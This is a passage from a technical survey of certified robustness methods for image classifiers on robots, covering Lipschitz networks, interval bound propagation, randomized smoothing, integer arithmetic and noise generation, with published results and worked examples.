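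Dividing a matrix by its largest singular value makes the layer 1-Lipschitz, but the layer then shrinks vectors in most other directions. Over many layers, the gap between the class scores can become tiny. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Many also replace ReLU with an activation that preserves length, such as taking absolute values or sorting values in pairs.

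Brau and colleagues describe three ways to impose the constraint:

- **In the loss:** a penalty pulls the weights towards orthogonal matrices. They only come close, so the limit is not strict.
- **In the layer:** training adjusts free numbers, and a fixed formula turns them into a matrix that always satisfies the limit.
- **In the optimiser:** the weights start as orthogonal matrices, and each training step moves them to another orthogonal matrix.

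One formula a layer can use is the Cayley transform, W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and A is a matrix whose entries all change sign when its rows and columns are swapped. A 2 × 2 matrix of this kind has rows (0, a) and (−a, 0), where a can be any number. For a = 0.5, the rows of W are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so W rotates every vector by about 53 degrees without changing its length.

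During training, *a* changes at every step, so the computer has to recalculate *W* and differentiate through the formula each time. After training, *a* is fixed, so the designer calculates *W* once and stores it, and the robot performs an ordinary matrix multiplication.

Two kinds of layer lose part of this advantage. Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) approximates one constrained layer with a series of convolutions, all of which the robot has to compute for each image. Other layers apply their constraint to spatial frequencies and need a Fourier transform and its inverse on every run, even with stored weights.

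The extra training time depends on the method. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) enforces the constraint in the optimiser. On eight H100 data-centre cards, a LipNeXt network with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes for one pass through the ImageNet training images, while BRONet, a 2025 network that uses Fourier transforms, took 10.5 minutes with 86 million parameters. For networks that label every pixel of an image, *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes the extra computation in training as limited.

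The constraint makes certificates valid but not necessarily large, so training must also widen the gap. One loss that does this is max(0, √2 ε − g), where g is the correct class's lead over its closest rival and ε is the target radius. It reaches zero once the image's certified radius reaches ε. A larger target usually lowers clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images). When Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt, its accuracy on ImageNet was 57.0% with a target radius of 0.14 and 41.0% with a target radius of 1. More training images raise certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the number of images added about five points.

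### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation checks whether any change of up to ε per pixel value could alter the class. Each number in the network becomes a range with a centre c and a half-width r. For the input, c is the pixel value and r is ε. A linear layer with weights W and bias b updates them as follows:

new centre = Wc + b

new half-width = |W|r

Here |W| is W with its minus signs removed. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes the calculation in this form. The calculation uses |W| because an attacker can push each input in whichever direction moves the output most. A ReLU sets any negative end of the range to zero, so a range from −0.1 to 0.3 becomes 0 to 0.3, whose centre and half-width are both 0.15.

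For example, suppose an attacker can change each pixel of a two-pixel image by up to 0.04, about 10 grey levels. One of the network's two hidden neurons computes the difference between the pixels, the other computes their sum, and each applies a ReLU to its result. The network's output is class A's score minus class B's.

| Quantity | Centre | Half-width | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.56 to 0.64 |
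| Pixel 2 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| Neuron 1 = pixel 1 − pixel 2 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 to 0.28 |
| Neuron 2 = pixel 1 + pixel 2 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 to 1.08 |
| Lead = neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.36 |

The lead is always positive, so no allowed change can make class B win, but the calculated range is wider than necessary. Pixel 2 cancels out of the sum, so the lead equals 2 × pixel 1 − 1 and stays between 0.12 and 0.28. The range is too wide because the method allows both neurons to reach their lowest values at once, although neuron 1 is lowest when pixel 2 is bright and neuron 2 is lowest when it is dark. The method therefore certifies only changes below 0.05, although class A wins for changes up to 0.10.

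This error can prevent a valid certificate but never creates a false one. It tends to grow with every layer, so the ranges in an ordinary deep network soon become too wide to be useful.

Each linear layer multiplies once by W and once by |W|, so the calculation takes about twice as long as a normal pass. It needs little extra memory for weights, because the computer can get |W| by ignoring the signs of the stored weights. If the certificate fails, the robot also needs a normal pass to get the class. Each calculation covers one value of ε, so finding the largest certified value takes several attempts. For example, halving the range from 0 to 8 grey levels six times locates it to within an eighth of a level. The same arithmetic also works for networks that compute in integers and networks that output control commands.

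### Training for narrow ranges

Certified training computes the loss from the worst case in the interval calculation, where the correct class gets its lowest possible score and the other classes get their highest. It adjusts the weights until the correct class scores highest even in that case. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) notes that training with these loose bounds has produced better networks than training with tighter ones, because the loose bounds change more smoothly as the weights change.

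Training on interval bounds alone lowers clean accuracy considerably, so newer methods combine the bounds with adversarial training. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, also trains the network to imitate the internal features of a teacher network that has the same design but was trained only adversarially. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which trains the network to imitate the teacher's class probabilities instead.

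Both get their certified accuracies from branch and bound rather than one interval pass. Branch and bound splits the proof into many cases and calculates a tighter bound for each. De Palma allows up to 600 seconds per image. When he varied how strongly the network imitated its teacher, branch and bound reached a higher peak certified accuracy than simpler bounds, including interval propagation.

A robot cannot spend 600 seconds certifying each frame, but it may be enough for designers to certify a test set beforehand. Certifying 500 images would take at most 83 hours. The proofs apply to the plain network, so the robot runs that network once per frame. A smoothed model certified in the same way would still need about 100 samples for each frame and could abstain on some of them.

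### Certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

LipNeXt has the highest certified ℓ2 accuracy among the 2025 and 2026 networks discussed here. It replaces convolutions with orthogonal matrices and steps that shift some channels of the image by one position. The table gives CIFAR-10 results from Hu and colleagues, with BRONet for comparison. "Extra images" means training also used images from a generative model. The exact radii are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255.

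| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, extra images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, extra images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Trained with extra images, BRONet comes within 1.3 points of the largest LipNeXt at the two larger radii and has less than a seventh of the parameters. For a robot with little memory, better training data is therefore more useful than a larger network.

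On ImageNet, a LipNeXt model with two billion parameters certified 41.2% of images at radius 0.14, and BRONet, with 86 million parameters and extra training images, certified 40.7%. At radius 1, a separately trained two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certified 22.4%.

The next table gives ℓ∞ results. AD-CERT and CC-Dist use a seven-layer convolutional network. SortNet is an older design that is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, and its figures come from the comparison by Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma.

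| Method | Images | Largest change per value | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CC-Dist | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 81.6% | 64.4% |
| SortNet | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| AD-CERT | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| CC-Dist | ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | 28.6% | 14.1% |

Brau and colleagues give a theorem that the ℓ∞ radius of a network like SortNet is half the gap between its two highest scores. This design therefore doesn't need branch and bound, and it has the highest certified accuracy in the table for changes of eight grey levels.

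### Comparison with smoothing at the same radius

Few of these results use the same radii as the published smoothing results. Some comparisons are still possible, because certified accuracy never rises as the radius grows. If a network's certified accuracy is 71.2% at radius 0.14 and 59.2% at 0.28, its certified accuracy at 0.25 must lie between those figures.

Using the conversion from the first section, a smoothed model on CIFAR-10 needs an ℓ2 radius of 0.43 to certify ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255 per value, and 1.74 for perturbations of 8/255. The smoothing column in the table uses the noise-trained models that Cohen and colleagues certified with 100,000 samples.

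| Images and perturbation | Network without sampling | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius 0.25 | 59.2% to 71.2% (LipNeXt, 64 million parameters) | 61% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 radius 0.14 | 41.2% (LipNeXt, two billion parameters) | at least 49% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ limit 2/255 | 65.1% (AD-CERT) | 43% to 61% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 40.4% (SortNet) | at most 14% |

The ℓ2 comparison on CIFAR-10 is undecided. Horváth and colleagues reached 66.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.25 with one smoothed network trained for consistent predictions, and this result is within LipNeXt's range. When trained with extra images, LipNeXt certifies at least 68.6% at that radius, but the smoothed networks did not have those images.

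Smoothing is clearly better on ImageNet, even against a network with two billion parameters. Cullen and colleagues similarly write that Lipschitz methods can be ten times faster than smoothing but often certify smaller radii. At radius 1, Hu and colleagues list no smoothing results next to their own. For ℓ∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10, the networks trained for that norm beat smoothing at both limits, and by a wide margin at 8/255.

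These comparisons favour smoothing in one respect, because they use 100,000 samples per image, more than a robot can draw for each frame. With 100 samples, a smoothed model keeps about half its average radius on CIFAR-10. A 1-Lipschitz network gives the same radius on the robot as in the laboratory, apart from rounding.

### Time, memory and energy on a robot

Hu and colleagues report training speeds but no inference times, so the figures here are estimates. LipNeXt applies each of its weights at every position of a grid laid over the image. If the smallest version uses an 8 × 8 grid, it needs about 4.3 billion multiplications per image, roughly 17 times as many as ResNet-110.

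At the speed Lin and colleagues measured for ResNet-110, a Jetson Orin Nano would take about 16 milliseconds, or half the time between frames, and use 0.24 joules at 15 watts. The standard smoothing certificate takes 92 seconds and about 1.4 kilojoules on the same board. The 16-millisecond estimate could be too high, because large matrix multiplications run efficiently on a graphics processor, or too low if the grid is finer. A designer should time the network on the board and measure the whole board's power.

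The weights also take up memory. Stored as 32-bit numbers, 64 million parameters take up 256 megabytes, which fits on a Jetson or a Raspberry Pi, but two billion take up 8 gigabytes. A microcontroller with a few megabytes could not hold the smallest LipNeXt even at one byte per weight. It would need a much smaller network, to which the accuracies in the tables do not apply.

### Advantages and weaknesses

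A 1-Lipschitz network gives both the class and the radius in one ordinary pass, which is its main advantage for a robot. The pass takes about the same time for every image, so the designer can reserve a fixed part of the processing time for each frame, and an attacker cannot prolong the pass with difficult images. An attacker cannot force abstentions either, since the network always returns a class. The radius is also valid on an altered frame, unlike a surrogate's estimate.

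Networks that can be certified without sampling also help in tasks where a few dozen noisy runs are not enough. One such task is robust conformal prediction, which gives the robot a set of classes that contains the right one with a chosen probability, even under attack. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) reports a test of a noise-trained ResNet-110 with 64 samples per CIFAR-10 image, in which every set contained all ten classes and was therefore uninformative.

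A certificate with no failure probability can still be wrong if the software is faulty. Brau and colleagues describe a check of the reference code for one such method, GloRo, that found errors an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded more often than the certificates allowed. Another risk is that a common way to calculate the largest singular value approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. A method that approaches the value from above avoids this.

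Rounding error is a smaller concern. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) estimates it at about 10⁻⁸ per layer in 32-bit arithmetic. A 1-Lipschitz network does not magnify such errors much, and the program can add them up during the forward pass and subtract the total from the certified radius.

Lower accuracy is the most serious disadvantage of these networks on difficult images. LipNeXt's best clean accuracy on ImageNet was 57.0%, compared with 67% for the smoothed ResNet-50 that Cohen and colleagues certified at σ = 0.25. For ℓ∞ certificates, the loss of accuracy depends on the perturbation size. AD-CERT's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 9.5 points below its teacher's at 2/255 and 19.9 points below at 8/255. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ2 norm, however, the smallest LipNeXt had a clean accuracy of 81.5%, while the smoothed model at σ = 0.25 had 77%.

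The methods also restrict the choice of network. Standard attention layers, the central part of transformers, have no Lipschitz limit, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Many small networks pose a different problem because they save computation with depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel of an image separately. Hu and colleagues prove that, with stride 1 and wrap-around edges, the only depthwise filters that always preserve length are shifts, with or without a change of sign. Any other depthwise filter with a limit of 1 shrinks some inputs and can reduce the gap, so a designer cannot expect good certificates just from constraining a MobileNet.

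Switching to one of these methods usually means training a new architecture from scratch, whereas smoothing can keep the existing architecture if it is retrained on noisy images. The switch is easiest to justify for a robot that sorts small image crops into a few classes, because these networks perform well on such images and sampling would take most of the time available for each frame. For many classes or large images, smoothing is the better choice on accuracy, with its certified accuracy measured beforehand.

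## Integer arithmetic, rounding errors and noise generation

The proofs behind certificates assume exact real numbers, but computers round. Small robots often round coarsely because they run their networks in 8-bit integers to save time and energy. Rounding inside a smoothed model's network doesn't invalidate the certificate, as long as the samples come from the rounded network. Rounding errors in the added noise can make it invalid, and researchers have used them to build a model that gets a false certificate.

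### Why a certificate does not carry over to an 8-bit network

Quantization replaces each weight and intermediate result with a whole number times a fixed scale. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.137 becomes 7, which stands for 0.14. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, but it uses a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit floating-point number, and a processor can multiply it faster and with less energy.

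A quantized layer multiplies integer inputs by integer weights, adds up the products and a bias, rescales the sum and rounds it down. For example, if the inputs are 100 and 40, the weights 3 and −2, and the bias 10, the sum is 230. Multiplying by a quarter gives 57.5, which the layer rounds down to 57. If a result is too large for the format, the layer outputs the largest value the format can hold.

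These errors rarely change the predicted class of a clear image, but they can change that of a borderline one, and smoothing produces many borderline images. Suppose the full-precision network (in 32-bit floating point) returns the top class on 85% of noisy copies and its 8-bit version on 80%. At σ = 0.25, the theorem gives radii of 0.26 and 0.21. A certificate of 0.25 for the first network is therefore not valid for the second.

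Networks certified without sampling can also become vulnerable to attack after quantization, according to earlier work cited in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022).

Ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide to such changes. *Recti-Q* (2026) reduced the weights of vision networks for robots to 4 bits and found almost no change in accuracy on the usual test images, but one network lost four points on other kinds of images, such as sketches. Attack tests can also mislead, by making low-precision networks look more robust than they are. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) discusses a study in which 8-bit networks resisted some attacks better than full-precision ones, and points out that the study used only existing attacks, none designed for such hardware.

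A "certified radius" for an 8-bit network may not cover attacks. *ProCerDCL* (2026) uses sampling to test compiled networks, some with simulated 8-bit rounding. With NVIDIA's compiler, its certified radii were identical on two generations of graphics card for all 200 test inputs. But these radii cover random perturbations, and for the 8-bit networks they were several times larger than the budget of an attack in a single direction.

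### Integer randomized smoothing

Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, adapted smoothing to processors that calculate only with integers. (They are not the group behind Laplace-Bridged Smoothing.) Their method, IntRS, changes four parts of the standard procedure:

- **Noise:** each pixel value gets whole-number noise from a discrete Gaussian distribution. The probability of adding j is proportional to e^(−j²/2s²), where s is the noise level measured in the same steps as j.
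- **Training:** the network trains on images with this noise, and each forward pass rounds the weights as the robot will. The weight updates ignore the rounding, because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. This is quantization-aware training.
- **Radius:** a stored table of the discrete distribution replaces the function Φ⁻¹.
- **Output:** the procedure returns the squared radius, which avoids a square root.

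Lin, Lou and colleagues do not explain how to compute the Clopper-Pearson bound with integers. A designer can avoid the problem by computing the radii in advance, because for a fixed number of samples the radius depends only on how many samples agree. A robot that draws 100 samples needs a table of 101 radii, which a desktop computer can calculate in high precision and round down.

### Speed and accuracy of IntRS

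The table gives the average time per image on a desktop computer with an Intel i7 processor. The speedups are calculated from the times.

| Images and network | Full precision | IntRS | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 194.4 s | 55.8 s | 3.5× |
| Caltech-101, ResNet-50 | 159.9 s | 29.5 s | 5.4× |

Lin, Lou and colleagues claim a speedup of four to five times. This fairly summarizes the two results together but overstates the gain on small images, which matter most for a robot with little time per frame. On an iPhone 11, the full-precision version took over eight minutes for one CIFAR-10 image. At the claimed speedup, IntRS would still need more than a minute and a half, or about 3,000 frames.

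The gain is more useful when the robot draws few samples. At the desktop speeds, one frame allows 17 full-precision samples or 59 integer samples, so switching to integers raises the largest possible radius from 0.43σ to 1.22σ. The saved models were about 40% smaller, although 8-bit weights alone would make them 75% smaller.

Quantization had little effect on smoothed predictions. With 100 samples at σ = 0.25, IntRS returned the right class for 73% of CIFAR-10 images and abstained on 15%, compared with 74% and 16% in full precision. With 1,000 samples, IntRS was right on 77% of images and the full-precision version on 79%. Because of a misprint, the published prediction procedure compares the test's p-value with 0.5 instead of α, so code that follows it would almost never abstain.

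The certificates are harder to compare. The table gives the certified accuracies that Lin, Lou and colleagues report for CIFAR-10. In the last column, the 8-bit network received ordinary Gaussian noise, rounded after it was added.

| σ | Radius | Full precision | IntRS | 8-bit, rounded noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 62% | 61% | 59% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 44% | 42% | 42% |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 43% | 39% | 33% |
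| 1.00 | 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 14% |

Lin, Lou and colleagues divide by the number of images on which the procedure did not abstain, whereas certified accuracy is usually a share of all images. If a method abstains on 30 of 100 images and certifies 35 correctly, its certified accuracy is 35%, but their formula gives 50%. A method can therefore improve its score by abstaining on difficult images. Multiplying their figure by the share of images without abstention, which they plot separately, gives the usual one. This share falls as σ rises, so the numbers for σ = 1.00 are the most inflated.

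### Are the IntRS radii correct?

Voráček and Hein object that the IntRS radii come from a formula for continuous noise and are therefore only approximate for discrete noise. In an appendix, they raise two further problems with the version that uses the discrete distribution.

The discrete distribution's inverse is a step function, so the table can return only evenly spaced radii. Actual distances between integer images do not fit this spacing. For example, changing two pixel values by one step each moves the image by √2 steps. If a step is one grey level, the possible radii are at most 0.004 apart, which hardly matters for a radius of 0.25.

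The other problem is a gap in the proof. According to the proof, the region behind a flat boundary at the distance given by the table contains exactly a fraction p of the noise. But on a staircase, two different values of p can give the same distance and therefore the same region, which cannot contain both fractions. Voráček and Hein could not confirm that the method is correct, but they did not show a false IntRS certificate either. The error may be tiny, but the published proof does not bound it.

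### A false certificate from floating-point noise

The guarantee of ordinary smoothing also has a gap in floating-point arithmetic. Voráček and Hein demonstrate it with a base model that takes a single number x, calculates (x − a) + a with a = 210/255, and returns class 1 if the result equals x and class 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic, the model would always return class 1.

An example with a computer that keeps three significant digits shows why the answer varies. Suppose a is 0.823. Adding noise of 0.00456 to a gives 0.82756, which the computer rounds to 0.828. Subtracting a leaves 0.005, and adding it back gives 0.828 again, so the base model returns class 1. Adding the same noise to 0 instead gives a noisy copy of 0.00456. Subtracting a gives −0.81844, which the computer rounds to −0.818. Adding a back gives 0.005, which differs from 0.00456, so the base model returns class 0. The base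 model's answer therefore depends on which number the noise was added to, because the rounding errors differ.

In actual 64-bit arithmetic with σ = 0.5, all 100,000 noisy copies of the input 210/255 returned class 1. A simple confidence bound then certifies a radius of 1.26, and the Clopper-Pearson bound certifies 1.9. But only 46% of the noisy copies of the input 0 returned class 1, so the smoothed model predicts class 0 there. The two inputs are 0.82 apart, which is less than either radius, so both certificates are wrong.

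The smoothing theorem relies on overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby images. In floating-point arithmetic, the two sets of copies can contain almost entirely different numbers. For many pixel values, Voráček and Hein found another value at most two grey levels away that could produce no more than 99% of the same noisy values. If half the values in a CIFAR-10 image are changed this way, the chance that a noisy copy of one image could also come from the other is at most 0.99^1536, or about 2 in 10 million.

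They extended the trick to images and built a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although each image has an adversarial example within distance 1. A company could hide such a classifier inside an ordinary network to pass a robustness test on known images. An ordinary network is unlikely to develop this behaviour by accident, but the theorem is supposed to hold for every base model.

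### Drawing sound noise with integers

Voráček and Hein's solution is to treat rounding as part of the base model. In theory, the procedure adds exact Gaussian noise to the image, rounds each value to a whole grey level and runs the network. The smoothing theorem covers this model like any other. Because the pixels are already whole numbers, rounding the noisy pixel gives the same result as rounding the noise and adding it to the pixel. The computer can therefore draw the rounded noise directly:

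1. Before deployment, calculate the probability that the noise rounds to j grey levels or fewer, for every j in a wide range. This probability is Φ((j + ½)/(255σ)). Multiply it by 2⁶⁴ and store the result as a threshold.
2. For each pixel value, draw a random 64-bit integer and find the first threshold above it. The matching j is the noise.
3. Add j to the pixel value, clip the sum to a fixed range and run the network.
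4. If a random integer equals a threshold exactly, the correct j is uncertain, so count that sample against the candidate class.
5. Compute the bound and the radius as usual.

The procedure needs only fair random bits. With 64-bit integers, the chance that any value is uncertain in 100,000 noisy copies of a 224 × 224 image is below 0.000004. Calculating the thresholds took four to six minutes on one processor core, and they can be reused for every image at the same σ. With the range used for CIFAR-10, the table has 3,571 entries and takes up 29 kilobytes, which fits on many microcontrollers. A narrower range would shrink the table without affecting soundness.

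On ordinary noise-trained networks, the sound procedure's certified accuracy was always within one percentage point of the usual procedure's, across three sets of ResNet-110 models and 500 CIFAR-10 images. On the counterexample, the sound procedure correctly certifies a radius of only 0.6.

This method also suits 8-bit networks. Because rounding and the network's 8-bit arithmetic are both part of the base model, the ordinary formula σΦ⁻¹(p) applies without a discrete version. Lin, Lou and colleagues rejected rounded Gaussian noise because they considered the rounding error too difficult to account for, but this method doesn't need to account for it.

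An 8-bit input can hold 256 values, but at σ = 0.5 most noisy values lie between −1.5 and 2.5, a range of about 1,020 grey levels. To fit this range, the robot can add the noise in 16-bit integers, divide by four and clip the result before passing it to the network. The certificate remains sound, but the network should be trained with the same steps. Neither group tests this combination. The closest evidence is the last column of the IntRS table, where rounded noise lowered the result only slightly at σ = 0.25 but halved it at σ = 1.00.

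### 16-bit inference and batches

Designers can certify a 16-bit floating-point network from its own samples, like any other compiled network, as long as the noisy images are correct. Adding the noise in 16-bit arithmetic risks making them incorrect, because rounding errors are around 10⁻⁴, compared with 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit.

Voráček and Hein considered a simpler fix, in which floating-point noise is added and the pixels are then rounded to steps of about 0.01, so that small errors usually disappear. In 32-bit arithmetic, about 0.3% of noisy CIFAR-10 images and 14% of noisy 224 × 224 images would still contain a value so close to a rounding boundary that an error could change how it rounds. In 16-bit arithmetic, about one value in a hundred would be that close, so practically every noisy image would contain one.

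Drawing the noise as integers avoids rounding errors in the noisy image. A 16-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number from −2,048 to 2,048 exactly, and the noisy CIFAR-10 pixels in Voráček and Hein's procedure stay between −1,530 and 1,785 grey levels. The robot should pass these whole numbers to the network unscaled and do the scaling inside the network.

The theorem also requires that the network's answer for one noisy copy does not depend on the other copies. Some quantization software breaks this rule by setting the scale for intermediate results at run time from the largest value in the whole batch, so one extreme copy can change the votes of the others. Fixed scales avoid this problem. They also made networks more tolerant of noise than scales set at run time in the tests of *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), though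 that work does not compute certificates. In the same work, training on noise improved noise tolerance far more than quantization did, and quantizing the noise-trained networks preserved that benefit.

### Attacks on the last decimal places

A computer can also round the certified radius up. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for attacks that exploit this. Their method finds the direction in which the class boundary is nearest, moves the image in that direction by almost exactly the certified radius, and then tries thousands of neighbouring floating-point images.

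The attack succeeded on up to 23% of images against linear classifiers that distinguish between two handwritten digits. In one case, the perturbation was shorter than the certified radius only in the 13th decimal place. The computed length of a perturbation is also rounded. When Jin and colleagues required the exact length to be within the radius, the highest success rate fell to 0.16%. They also found violations for 16% of the images they attacked on a small neural network that a solver-based verifier had certified.

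Their results for randomized smoothing are less convincing. The table gives the share of certified images that they attacked successfully in tests with a small network and two classes of digits.

| σ | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 8.81% | 0.38% |
| 5 | 17.00% | 2.56% |
| 7 | 21.11% | 4.79% |

Voráček and Hein could not reproduce these attacks and suspect that they succeeded through sampling luck. Jin and colleagues apparently counted an attack as successful whenever a simple majority of the samples went to the wrong class, without testing whether that majority was statistically significant. They also tried 1,000 altered images for each original, so some were likely to succeed by chance. The table supports this explanation, because drawing more samples reduces the effect of chance but does not affect rounding errors.

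Jin and colleagues recommend calculating the radius with interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper limit for every intermediate result and always rounds them outwards. They then report the lower limit of the radius. This reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero. Subtracting a small constant from every radius is not a reliable defence, because rounding errors grow with the number of operations.

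Smoothing on a robot can use the simpler method of comparing squared distances, because the squared distance between two images, measured in grey levels, is always a whole number. A radius of 0.5 is 127.5 grey levels, whose square is 16,256.25, so the robot can store 16,256 as the limit and compare squared distances with it exactly.

### Generating noise on the robot

A noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072 random values, so 100 samples per frame at 30 frames a second require 9.2 million values a second. A 224 × 224 image needs 49 times as many. Voráček and Hein measured the computational requirements of their procedure on a V100, with 100,000 samples for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

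| Images and network | Usual noise | Sound noise, reused | Sound noise, new for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

Generating new noise took more than twice as long as everything else for CIFAR-10 and about 14 times as long for ImageNet. Voráček and Hein attribute the slowness to their implementation, and a faster search through the thresholds should help. But noise generation could take an even larger share of the time on a robot, because a smaller network reduces the computation and not the amount of noise needed.

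Generating the discrete Gaussian noise for IntRS was slower still, taking Lin, Lou and colleagues over three minutes for one training batch. If the batch held 256 images, as in their training settings, noise for one image took about 0.7 seconds, and noise for 100,000 copies would take about 20 hours. Their time of 55.8 seconds therefore cannot include noise from this generator. A designer should check whether a published time per certificate includes noise generation.

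Storing noise takes little memory for small images. With two bytes per value, 100 noise patterns take 0.6 megabytes for CIFAR-10 images and 30 megabytes for 224 × 224 images. When Voráček and Hein reloaded stored noise from files for every image, certification took 7% longer on CIFAR-10 and 43% longer on ImageNet.

### What reusing noise does to the guarantee

The Clopper-Pearson bound requires the noise patterns for one image to be independent. Cutting overlapping patterns from one large block of stored noise violates this requirement, and so does using each pattern twice with opposite signs. The bound can then be too high, even for a single image.

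Reusing the same independent patterns across test images is a less serious problem. The failure probability for each image is still α, as Voráček and Hein note, but the failures are no longer independent. One unlucky set of patterns could produce false certificates for many similar images. The earlier formula for correcting certified accuracy on a test set assumes independent failures, so it does not apply. A designer can divide α by the number of images instead. For 500 images and α = 0.001, all certificates are then true with probability 99.9%. With 100,000 samples, this lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.81σ to 3.65σ.

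Reusing noise is much riskier while the robot is operating, because the guarantee assumes that the image was chosen without regard to the noise. An attacker who knows the 40 noise patterns stored on a robot only has to find an image for which the classifier gives all 40 noisy copies the same wrong class. The robot would then certify that class at a radius of 1σ, even if the classifier would give most other noisy copies a different class. Smoothed predictions fail in the same way. Even without an attacker, a robot looking at an unchanging scene would repeat an unlucky result in every frame.

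A robot that may face attacks should therefore use each pattern for one frame and then replace it. It can generate new patterns while idle and store them in memory. Voráček and Hein also recommend a cryptographically secure random number generator, whose output nobody can feasibly distinguish from true randomness. Reusing noise during training is harmless, since training only determines the base model, but the patterns used for certification must be new to the network.

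### Certified training for integer networks

A network that runs entirely in integers can also get a certificate without noise. Lechner and colleagues extended interval bound propagation, described in the previous section, to 8-bit networks. Rounding and clipping never reverse the order of two numbers, so the method can apply them to both ends of a range. If a layer's sum lies between 150 and 410, and the layer multiplies it by a quarter and rounds down, the result lies between 37 and 102. The ranges describe the integer calculation itself, so the certificate needs no separate allowance for rounding.

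Training again computes its loss from the worst case within the ranges, and the weight updates ignore the rounding, as in quantization-aware training. After training, the verification procedure computes the ranges for all allowed changes to an image. If the ranges do not prove robustness, the procedure searches for an attack. If it finds none, it splits the set of changes in two and repeats the process on each half. An integer image has a finite number of possible changes, so given enough time, the procedure always finds either a proof or an attack.

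The table gives certified accuracy when an attacker can change each 8-bit input value by up to one or four steps. Lechner and colleagues allowed 20 seconds per image. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale images of clothing. Weight decay is a training penalty that keeps weights small.

| Images | No change | 1 step | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
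| Fashion-MNIST | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10, weight decay 0.0001 | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10, weight decay 0.00005 | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-10, weight decay 0.00001 | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

An earlier method for quantized networks had certified 53% of the digits and 36% of the clothing images at four steps. Splitting contributed little to the improvement. A single range calculation combined with an attack search left 19.2% of the clothing images undecided at four steps, and splitting reduced this to 18.5%. A robot could therefore get most of these certificates from one range calculation per frame.

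On CIFAR-10, training produced either an accurate network without certificates or a certified one with poor accuracy. Lechner and colleagues traced this to clipping. The ranges calculated during training are much wider than the actual values, so they are clipped at the smallest and largest numbers the format can hold. Small changes to the weights then don't change the ranges, and training stops improving them. The researchers suggest choosing each layer's scale to fit the ranges instead of the actual values.

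The certificate also assumes that the stored weights are intact. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) deals with attackers who change bits of the network itself.

For colour images, smoothing is currently the better choice, even against attackers who may change every value by one step. On CIFAR-10, such a change has an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.22. The full-precision smoothed model of Cohen and colleagues certified 61% of images at radius 0.25, which covers any such change, compared with 34.1% for the best integer network here. For simple grey images with few classes, such as printed digits or symbols, the integer network is more attractive because it needs no random numbers.

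## Choosing, pruning and re-certifying a small model

A smaller base model takes less time per sample, so the robot can draw more samples per frame. To get useful certificates, a designer can train a small network on noisy images or put a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. Training a small network is better for most robots, because a denoiser must also run on every sample and the best ones are large.

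### Diffusion models as denoisers

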